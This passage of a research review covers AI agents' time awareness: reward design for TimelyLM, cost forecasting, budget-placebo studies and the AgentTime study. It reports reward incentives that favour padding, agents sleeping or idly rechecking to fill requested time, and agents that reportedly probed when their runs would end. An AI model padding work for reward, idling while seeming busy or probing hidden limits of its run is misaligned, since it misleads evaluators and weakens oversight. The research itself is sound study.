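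Their own model, TimelyLM-8B, is a version of Qwen3-8B. It first learned to imitate larger models working to time limits. It then went through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned the most reward. For an answer that takes time t under a limit T, the reward is

- 0 if the answer is late,
- r_f if it is on time but wrong,
- r_f + r + λ sin(πt / 2T) if it is on time and right.

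On the questions, r_f is 0.1, r is 0.5 and λ is 0.4. A correct answer on time earns at least 0.6 and a wrong one at most 0.1, so the agent has little reason to rush. The reward can still slightly favour guessing over the risk of being late. Suppose an agent close to the deadline has a 45% chance of being right if it answers now. If it continues, it has a 40% chance of being late, but an 80% chance of being right if it finishes on time. Guessing earns about 0.51 on average and continuing about 0.49, although continuing produces the right answer more often (48% of the time).

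The incentive to fill time is stronger. In an example from Ma and colleagues' paper, TimelyLM works out the height of a cylinder in 1.36 seconds, with a limit of 5.31 seconds. Its answer would earn about 0.76, and the same answer after five seconds would earn almost 1. The sine curve flattens towards the deadline, so the last tenth of the time adds only 0.005, which isn't worth even a 1% risk of being late. The example shows that TimelyLM doesn't always use up its time. But Ma and colleagues also cite its longer reasoning under longer limits as evidence of time awareness, and the bonus would encourage longer reasoning even if the extra reasoning were useless.

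The bonus is easier to exploit on the machine-learning tasks, because any accuracy above zero qualifies for it. Accuracy contributes at most 0.5 to the reward. If λ were also 0.4 on these tasks, using all of the time instead of half would add 0.12 to the reward, more than the 0.10 added by raising accuracy from 70% to 90%.

*Timely Machine* doesn't test a model trained with the deadline but without the bonus, so the bonus may not be necessary. *Engagement Process* (2026) describes a simpler reward of 1 for a correct answer within the budget and 0 for anything else. *Reward-rate Policy Gradient for Efficient Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (Tian and Yang, 2026) does the opposite of Ma and colleagues and penalizes each action for the time it takes. Within a fixed time, its small model earned 19.2% more reward on machine-learning competitions than one trained with ordinary reinforcement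 learning, and 85.7% more on NanoGPT.

### What the training improved

Averaged over the time limits, TimelyLM-8B beat the untrained Qwen3-8B on every part of Timely-Eval:

| Tasks | Qwen3-8B | TimelyLM-8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (mathematics) | 71.2 | 78.0 |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 40.0 | 42.5 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 37.5 | 49.5 |
| Four text games, average score | 24.4 | 48.4 |
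| Four machine-learning tasks, average accuracy | 32.6 | 82.1 |

The largest gains are the weakest evidence of better time management. All four test games were among the 16 used for training, and TimelyLM apparently also trained on the same four machine-learning tasks it was tested on. More time hardly improved the machine-learning scores, so on those tasks TimelyLM probably just learned to write working code.

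The questions are a better test, particularly when the time limit is 0.75 times the usual duration. TimelyLM finished 53.3% of AIME problems on time, compared with 30.0% for Qwen3-8B, but imitation alone had already raised this to 46.7%. On MATH, imitation accounted for the whole improvement, from 48% to 56%. Reinforcement learning for correctness alone, with no time limit, erased most of the gain on AIME and all of it on MATH.

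TimelyLM finished many more AIME problems on time than Qwen3-8B but got only a few more right. If the set had 30 problems, as the percentages suggest, TimelyLM finished 16 and got 10 right, while Qwen3-8B finished 9 and got 8 right.

### Estimating what a task still needs

An agent that knows how much budget remains may still not know how much it needs. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BAGEN*, recorded runs by five models on block-pushing puzzles, search questions, software bugs and a simulated warehouse business. They then showed each model its own run up to a given turn and asked for a range for the remaining cost, or the answer "impossible" if it couldn't finish within the budget. (*AgentTime* tests forecasts of running time.)

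In all four settings, all five models underestimated the remaining cost more often than they overestimated it. On successful runs, the true cost fell within the predicted range at most about half the time. The models that performed best on the tasks weren't the most accurate at predicting cost. Claude Opus 4.7 fixed the most software bugs (71.9%), but its ranges were right 30.3% of the time, compared with 44.3% for GPT-5.2 Instant, which fixed 57.8%.

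On runs that eventually failed, the models still predicted success more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget, and mostly changed their answer only in the last fifth. Even so, stopping a run the first time the model answered "impossible" would have saved 28 to 64% of the tokens in failed runs, depending on the model, and lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. The real savings would be smaller, because a working agent would also use tokens to make the estimates.

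Training improved predictions of success or failure more than it improved cost ranges. On the puzzles, Lin and colleagues raised a small Qwen model's accuracy at predicting success or failure from 25.5% to about 90%, but its ranges still contained the true cost only 47% of the time. Trained models kept only 17 to 36% of their reward when moved to a different task.

### Whether the information itself helps

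Budget Tracker adds text to the prompt, and extra text can change an agent's results whatever it says. Nabi, Ul Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?*, controlled for this with a placebo. Their agents repaired short programs under a token cap that allowed about two attempts, and the prompts differed by a single sentence:

| Condition | Programs repaired |
|---|---|
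| No practical cap, no added sentence | 73.5% |
| Cap, no added sentence | 53.5% |
| Cap, sentence stating the cap | 57.9% |
| Cap, sentence about something else | 60.7% |

Agents scored 4.4 points higher when told the cap, but they did at least as well when told instead that the task belonged to a batch of evaluations, so the gain may not come from knowing the cap. A countdown at every turn was also no better than an irrelevant message at every turn (58.0% against 58.7%).

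Some of Budget Tracker's smaller gains may therefore come from the added text. But its 18.6-point gain on software bugs is much larger than the placebo's 7.2, and the agents in the placebo experiment had little use for the information. The harness tested every program they wrote, so they didn't need to submit anything before the cutoff. Nabi and colleagues add that an agent can count its remaining actions exactly but not its remaining tokens, so their result may not apply to caps on tool calls. It also may not apply to the long tasks for which Anthropic's *Task budgets* gives Claude models a token countdown.

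Some models don't adjust well even when they know their budget. In *EcoAgent-Bench* (2026), GPT-5.4 used an expensive research tool on only 3 of the 115 questions that called for it, though its budget was large enough. Lamb, Golinski and colleagues told two small Qwen models their total and remaining budget at every turn of a task (*Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, 2026). With 36 steps, the larger model succeeded within budget only 37% of the time and the smaller one 19%.

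Training on rewards that penalize going over budget raised these rates considerably, and the improvement carried over to a different benchmark. One of the most reliable rewards gave credit only for success within the budget. When Lamb and colleagues added a fixed penalty for every overrun, agents kept to their budgets better but succeeded less often, perhaps because they became hesitant near the limit.

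The best evidence that an untrained agent benefits from knowing its budget comes from software repair tasks with a cap on tool calls that often cuts runs short. On customer-service tasks, the gain of 7.7 points under the tightest cap is promising but no larger than a placebo might produce. The gains on web search are even smaller.

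## AgentTime: whether agents can work for the time they are given

The BATS study set only a maximum number of tool calls, so an agent could stop early and still stay within the limit. Users sometimes want an agent to use all the time they give it, for example when they ask it to keep improving a program for the next two hours. In *AgentTime*, Michael Ofengenden and Maksym Andriushchenko made requests of this kind to three agents on 222 tasks. GPT-6 Astra ended 63% of its runs within 5% of the requested time, while Claude Fable 5.1 did so in only 4%. But on nearly two thirds of the tasks, an agent scored the same on its longest request as on its shortest, although the longest was typically 16 times as long.

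### A request to fill the time

The tasks come from 18 existing benchmarks and range from multiple-choice science questions to the computer work of OSWorld 2.0 and the model training of PostTrainBench. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko removed the benchmarks' own time limits and budgets. They ended each prompt by telling the agent to work on the task "for a full" 20 minutes, or some other period, and to complete it as well as possible in that time. Each agent ran every task three times from scratch, and the requested time was usually four times longer with each run, such as 1.25, 5 and 20 minutes. Requested times ranged from one minute to 60 hours.

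The results show how well agents work for as long as they are asked to. An agent that does this badly may still be good at finishing before a deadline.

Agents could stop at any time, and nobody prompted them to continue. The harness had a hidden cutoff at twice the longest request for the task, which 41 of the 1,991 runs reached. The cutoff was the same for all three runs of a task, so on a question with requests of 1.25, 5 and 20 minutes, an agent asked to work for 1.25 minutes could run for 40 minutes, 32 times the request, before the harness stopped it.

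Agents may discover a hidden cutoff. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko see control over running time as a possible safety concern as well as a useful skill because of an investigation by Sydney Von Arx and colleagues, who reported that agents believed to come from internal OpenAI runs had used an external "heartbeat" to probe when their runs would end.

Fable ran in Claude Code, and Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol ran in Codex, all at maximum reasoning effort. Agents could check the time in both harnesses. On the closed-book questions, the researchers gave them a clock as their only tool.

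### How closely the agents kept to it

A run counts as on time if it lasts between 0.95 and 1.05 times the requested time. A second measure, the deviation, gives the typical size of a miss as the geometric mean of the factors by which runs miss the requested time. If a run lasts t minutes and the request was for r minutes, the factor is the larger of t/r and r/t, so runs of 10 and 40 minutes both miss a 20-minute request by a factor of 2.

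The third measure compares runs of the same task. It is the slope b of a line fitted to the logarithms of running time and requested time, so multiplying the requested time by k multiplies the running time by k^b. The slope would be 1 for an agent that scaled its work in proportion to the request and 0 for one that ignored it. With a slope of 0.90, a request 16 times as long gives a running time 16^0.90, or about 12.1, times as long.

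| Agent | On time | Early | Late | Deviation | Slope | Running time with a request 16 times as long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 63% | 3% | 34% | 1.18× | 0.90 | 12.1× |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 39% | 13% | 48% | 1.77× | 0.58 | 5.0× |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 4% | 55% | 41% | 2.86× | 0.24 | 1.9× |

The 5% margin is very strict for short requests. For a 75-second request, it allows less than four seconds either way, which an agent can easily use up in one step. Of Astra's 247 misses, 167 were overruns of a task's shortest request. On the two longer requests, Astra was on time in at least 82% of runs, so its overall figure of 63% probably understates how well it keeps time on longer jobs.

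Fable overran 79% of the shortest time requests, running for a median of 1.8 times the requested time, and stopped early on 89% of the longest, running for a median of 0.3 times the requested time. People show a similar pattern when they judge durations, overestimating short ones and underestimating long ones. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko's simpler explanation is that Fable mostly works for as long as the task needs.

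The exception is open-ended tasks, where there is always more to build or optimize. On the 31 tasks of this kind, drawn from five benchmarks, Fable's slope was 0.77, compared with 0.16 on the rest. At those slopes, if the requested time were 16 times as long, Fable would work about 8.5 times as long on the open-ended tasks and 1.6 times as long on the others. This fits the results from OWE-Bench, whose tasks are all open-ended. Cole and colleagues found that the newer Claude Fable 5.2 used 82 to 88% of its time limit on that benchmark, at limits ranging from 1/128 of the normal time to the full amount.

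An agent can have a good slope and still miss the requested time by a wide margin. On one programming-contest task, Fable stopped after 3.6, 12 and 61 minutes when asked to work for 10, 40 and 150. Its running time grew about 17-fold as the request grew 15-fold, which is close to proportional, but it left around 60 to 70% of the time unused in every run.

An agent also has to check the time to keep to a duration, and few do so without a reason. Zheng and colleagues found that agents checked the time in only 10.1% of runs on AutoLab, where they had a time budget but weren't asked to use all of it.

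### Swapping the harnesses

Astra and Sol shared a harness, so the gap between them comes from the models. Fable's results could partly reflect Claude Code. To find out, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko ran Fable in Codex and Astra in Claude Code on 18 closed-book questions and 16 other tasks, with requests of up to 80 minutes. Each row covers the same 98 combinations of task and request:

| Model | Harness | On time | Deviation | Slope |
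|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Claude Code | 5% | 3.14× | 0.07 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Codex | 1% | 2.99× | 0.23 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Codex | 61% | 1.10× | 0.92 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Claude Code | 27% | 1.34× | 0.78 |

The two models' slopes differed by about 0.7 in both harnesses, while changing the harness shifted each model's slope by about 0.15. Most of the gap therefore comes from the model rather than the harness.

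The harness made more difference to how often Astra was on time, but that comparison is less controlled because the swapped runs also went through a different provider. When the researchers repeated 20 of Astra's Codex runs through the new provider without changing the harness, the number on time fell from 12 to 7. Astra's steps in Claude Code also took a median of 25 seconds each, too long to hit a 75-second target reliably, and all 72 of its misses there were overruns.

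Fable's transcripts show that it tended to do most of its thinking before it first checked the clock, and then counted the requested time from that reading, which is one way it overran. In one Codex run with a request of 75 seconds, it thought about a chemistry question for ten minutes, checked the clock to pace itself, and answered after 15 minutes. Fable also wrote more in Codex than in Claude Code, with a median of 1.6 times as many output tokens on the same questions, but it answered fewer correctly (43 of 54, compared with 48).

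### Sleeping and rechecking

An agent can finish exactly on time and still waste much of its time. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko read the transcripts of on-time runs to see what the agents were doing towards the end. They counted an agent as working if its result changed in the last fifth of the run or if a job it needed was running.

Of 49 on-time Astra runs on tasks other than closed-book questions, only 11 met this test. In 24, Astra rechecked earlier work, and in 14 it appeared to finish and then ran a command to sleep until the time was up. Sol slept in 3 of its 13 such runs. Fable, which was the worst at keeping time, met the test in all four of its on-time runs, but four runs are too few to establish a pattern.

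The researchers could classify 158 Astra runs with timestamped transcripts. Of these, 14 (9%) included sleeping and 74 (47%) included rechecking. The sleeping rate is lower than the 14 in 49 above because the 158 runs also include closed-book questions and runs that ended early or late. Neither sleeping rate is a good estimate for the whole suite, because the 49 on-time runs came mostly from three benchmarks and the 158 are less than a quarter of Astra's 666 runs.

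Counting sleep commands also misses other ways of waiting. On one science question, Fable had its answer about 20 seconds into a 75-second request, then checked the clock repeatedly until the time had passed. Rechecking an answer is harder to judge because it can catch real mistakes.

The instruction partly caused the padding. An agent that has answered a multiple-choice question may have nothing useful left to do, and Ofengenden and Andriushchenko agree that a fast answer is better in such cases. They argue that the agent should at least be candid about how it spent the time. Sleeping also matters to evaluators because a curve of score against requested time can flatten when the agent goes idle, much as AutoLab's curve flattened partly because agents had stopped.

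### What the extra time bought

The score was the same at the shortest and longest request on 62% of tasks for Fable, 63% for Sol and 64% for Astra. It rose on 23 to 25% of tasks and therefore fell on roughly 12 to 15%.

Some of these changes are due to chance, because each agent ran each task only once per request. An agent with a 50% chance of passing a task, however long it works, will get different scores on two runs half the time, with rises as likely as falls. An excess of rises over falls is better evidence that time helped. For Astra, the excess is about 10 percentage points, which suggests a real benefit on a minority of tasks.

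Many tasks also left little room for the score to rise, so an unchanged score doesn't always mean that more work was useless. Closed-book questions make up 52 of the 222 tasks, and Astra answered 96% of the science questions correctly across all its runs. Another 58 tasks are also scored only as pass or fail, so improving a solution that already passes doesn't raise the score. By contrast, Fable failed all 12 tasks from CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published research, at every duration.

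Agents also didn't do 16 times as much work. Fable ran only about 1.9 times as long on the longest requests, so its results mostly show that asking it to work longer has little effect. Astra is a better test because it ran about 12 times as long, but it spent some of that time sleeping or going over finished work.

When a task leaves room for improvement, asking an agent to work longer can raise its score substantially. On one OSWorld task, Fable stopped with a score of 36% when asked to work for 15 minutes and reached 100% when asked to work for 60. This is a single pair of runs, so luck may have contributed, but an evaluator who saw only the 15-minute run would have badly underestimated what Fable could do.

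OWE-Bench contrasts with AgentTime's overall result, since all six models that Cole and colleagues tested at several time limits scored higher with more time. Task selection can explain much of the difference. OWE-Bench has continuous scores with no pass mark, and its designers rejected any task in its current form if a leading agent got two thirds of the way to the estimated ceiling. They therefore selected tasks with room to improve, while AgentTime includes many tasks that agents either solve quickly or can't solve at all.

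Longer limits raised Claude Opus 5.5's scores on some of these engineering tasks even when it didn't use all the time allowed. It scored 7.1 points higher on forecasting storm surges with an eight-hour limit than with a four-hour one. On the aircraft task, raising the stated limit from eight hours to sixteen added 10.8 points (95% confidence interval 2.1 to 19.3), and Opus worked for 8.9 hours instead of 2.5.

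Cole and colleagues also tested whether two shorter attempts could replace a long one. Opus and GPT-6.1 Sol worked on five tasks, either once with the full time or twice with half the time each. After two short attempts, they submitted the one that did better on the practice cases. The single long attempt scored 5.7 points higher on average, and it would still have scored 3.4 points higher if the better short attempt had always been submitted.

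The returns diminish. On two of the tasks, scores rose by about 9 points in the second quarter of a full-length run and by 2 in the last quarter. An extra hour in a new run added half a point, which could be chance. Some agents on the aircraft task kept working after reaching their best design and submitted a worse one.

A longer limit therefore helps most when the work is open-ended and the agent will use the extra time. AISI's larger token budgets likewise produced big gains on some benchmarks and almost none on others. An average over a mixed suite such as AgentTime's mainly reflects the proportion of tasks on which scores can still improve.

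### Forecasting how long a task will take

An agent planning its work needs to know how long the work will take. On PostTrainBench, Claude Opus 4.5 started a training job that needed nearly 15 hours under a ten-hour limit. To measure this skill separately, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked each agent to forecast its running time on all 222 tasks. In separate runs, the agents then did the tasks with no time limit or requested duration:

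| | Claude Fable 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median forecast | 15 min | 15 min | 15 min |
| Median running time | 13 min | 10 min | 6 min |
| Forecasts that were too high | 63% | 66% | 83% |
| Average ratio of forecast to running time | 1.3× | 1.4× | 3× |
| Typical miss in either direction | 2.6× | 2.9× | 3.8× |

Astra kept to requested durations far better than Fable, but its forecasts of running time were slightly worse. An agent can keep to a requested duration by checking the clock, but to forecast its running time it has to know how much work is coming. The forecasts were still somewhat useful because they rose roughly in proportion to the true running time.

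People tend to err the other way and underestimate how long their own work will take. The models in *BAGEN* also tended to underestimate what they still needed, but they were estimating different resources on different tasks, partway through a run, so that result doesn't directly contradict the one in *AgentTime*.

Agents may overestimate the time they need because they know more about how long people take than about their own speed. In a preliminary experiment, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked models the same question about their own time and about a skilled professional's. Claude Fable 5's estimates were about four times as long for the professional as for itself, and Sol's were about three times as long. For rebuilding LuaJIT, a fast implementation of the Lua programming language, Fable 5 estimated 8 hours for itself and 4,000 hours for a person. The models evidently allow for working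 faster than people, but perhaps not enough.

*Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (Garikaparthi, 2026) found similar errors in older models on 68 tasks, most of which took seconds. The median forecast was 6.1 times the real duration for GPT-5 and 3.6 times for GPT-4o, while two small open models underestimated the duration. The models also compared pairs of tasks in which the one labelled harder finished sooner. GPT-5 picked the longer task in only 2 of 11 pairs, significantly worse than chance, apparently because it judged duration by difficulty.

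The size of the error depends heavily on the tasks. An earlier post from the AgentTime project, *your agents are not time aware* (2026), reported an average overestimate of 9.9 times for Sol, compared with 3 times in the later paper. The post counted only successful runs, and its suite had 60 science questions, while the later suite has 28. Agents overestimated short tasks the most, so a suite with more quick questions would raise their average overestimate.

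### Remembering how long it took

Estimating how long a run took should be easier than forecasting it, because the agent has a record of the run. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked each agent how long its finished runs on 23 tasks had taken, and removed sources of information in stages. The answers were almost exact when the agent had a tool that reported the elapsed time. They were about as accurate when the agent had only its ordinary tools, when it had no tools, and when the model saw only a reconstructed transcript.

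The answers became much worse when the researchers also removed timestamps and other mentions of time. Sol's typical miss grew from a factor of 1.07 to a factor of 5.38. Astra's and Fable's grew to about 2.6, which was 2.5 times Astra's earlier miss and 1.9 times Fable's. Astra at first gave no number in 29 of 46 answers, so the researchers had to ask again for its best estimate.

Agents therefore seem to tell how much time has passed mainly by reading it in text. Even without a clock, an ordinary transcript contains clues such as file dates, build logs and messages like "Finished in 2.34s", and many agents searched their own records for them.

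The experiment exaggerates the effect of timestamps in one respect, because this last condition also removed the model's encrypted reasoning. Most of the running time on a closed-book question goes into reasoning, so without it the model sees only a short exchange, with little sign of how long it thought. These questions accounted for most of the error for Sol and Astra. On the other 13 tasks, the typical error was a factor of 2.0 for Fable, 1.7 for Sol and 1.4 for Astra, much smaller than if the models had lost track of time entirely.

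The length of a transcript is a clue to how long the agent ran. In a preliminary study of 200 runs in each harness, the number of visible events had a correlation of 0.91 with running time in Claude Code, while the agents' own estimates had a correlation of 0.86. In Codex, the correlations were 0.52 and 0.48. Counting events would have tracked running time at least as well as the agents' estimates did.

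Agents without a clock may also copy each other's time estimates. *your agents are not time aware* describes AI Village, a project in which several agents work together on computers. After an agent acknowledged another's estimate, its own next guess was within 2 minutes of that number, compared with 19 minutes in matched cases. One agent reported "80+ minutes" of work after 74 minutes, a second confirmed the figure within 25 seconds, and a third then adopted it.

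### Single runs and few long tasks

Each agent made one run per task and request, so a surprising result on one task, such as Fable's jump on OSWorld, could be ordinary variation. The averages over hundreds of runs are more reliable, but they cover three agents from two companies, and newer models such as GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 may behave differently.

Ofengenden and Andriushchenko used only one wording for the request, so they couldn't measure how much the wording matters. "Work for a full hour" might produce more padding than "use up to an hour if it helps". All the agents also used maximum reasoning effort, which makes it harder to stop after a minute or two. Lower effort might have reduced Fable's overruns on short requests without helping it fill long ones.

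Serving speed was also uncontrolled. The runs used a mix of subscriptions, direct access and an intermediary, and the same model can take longer per step through one than through another. When the researchers repeated 35 of Fable's question runs through the intermediary, changing nothing else, its deviation fell from 3.78 to 2.95. Swapping the harness changed Fable's deviation on the questions by about the same amount.

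The study provides limited evidence about very long runs, even though the requested times ranged from one minute to 60 hours. Only four tasks had requests longer than 8.3 hours, two from METR and two from PostTrainBench. The PostTrainBench requests went up to 30 hours, but only 7 of the 17 runs on those tasks produced a trained model that the researchers could grade. That is far too few to show what agents achieve with more than the usual ten hours. More repetitions would have been expensive, since the project had already used about $93,000 worth of model access and hardware.
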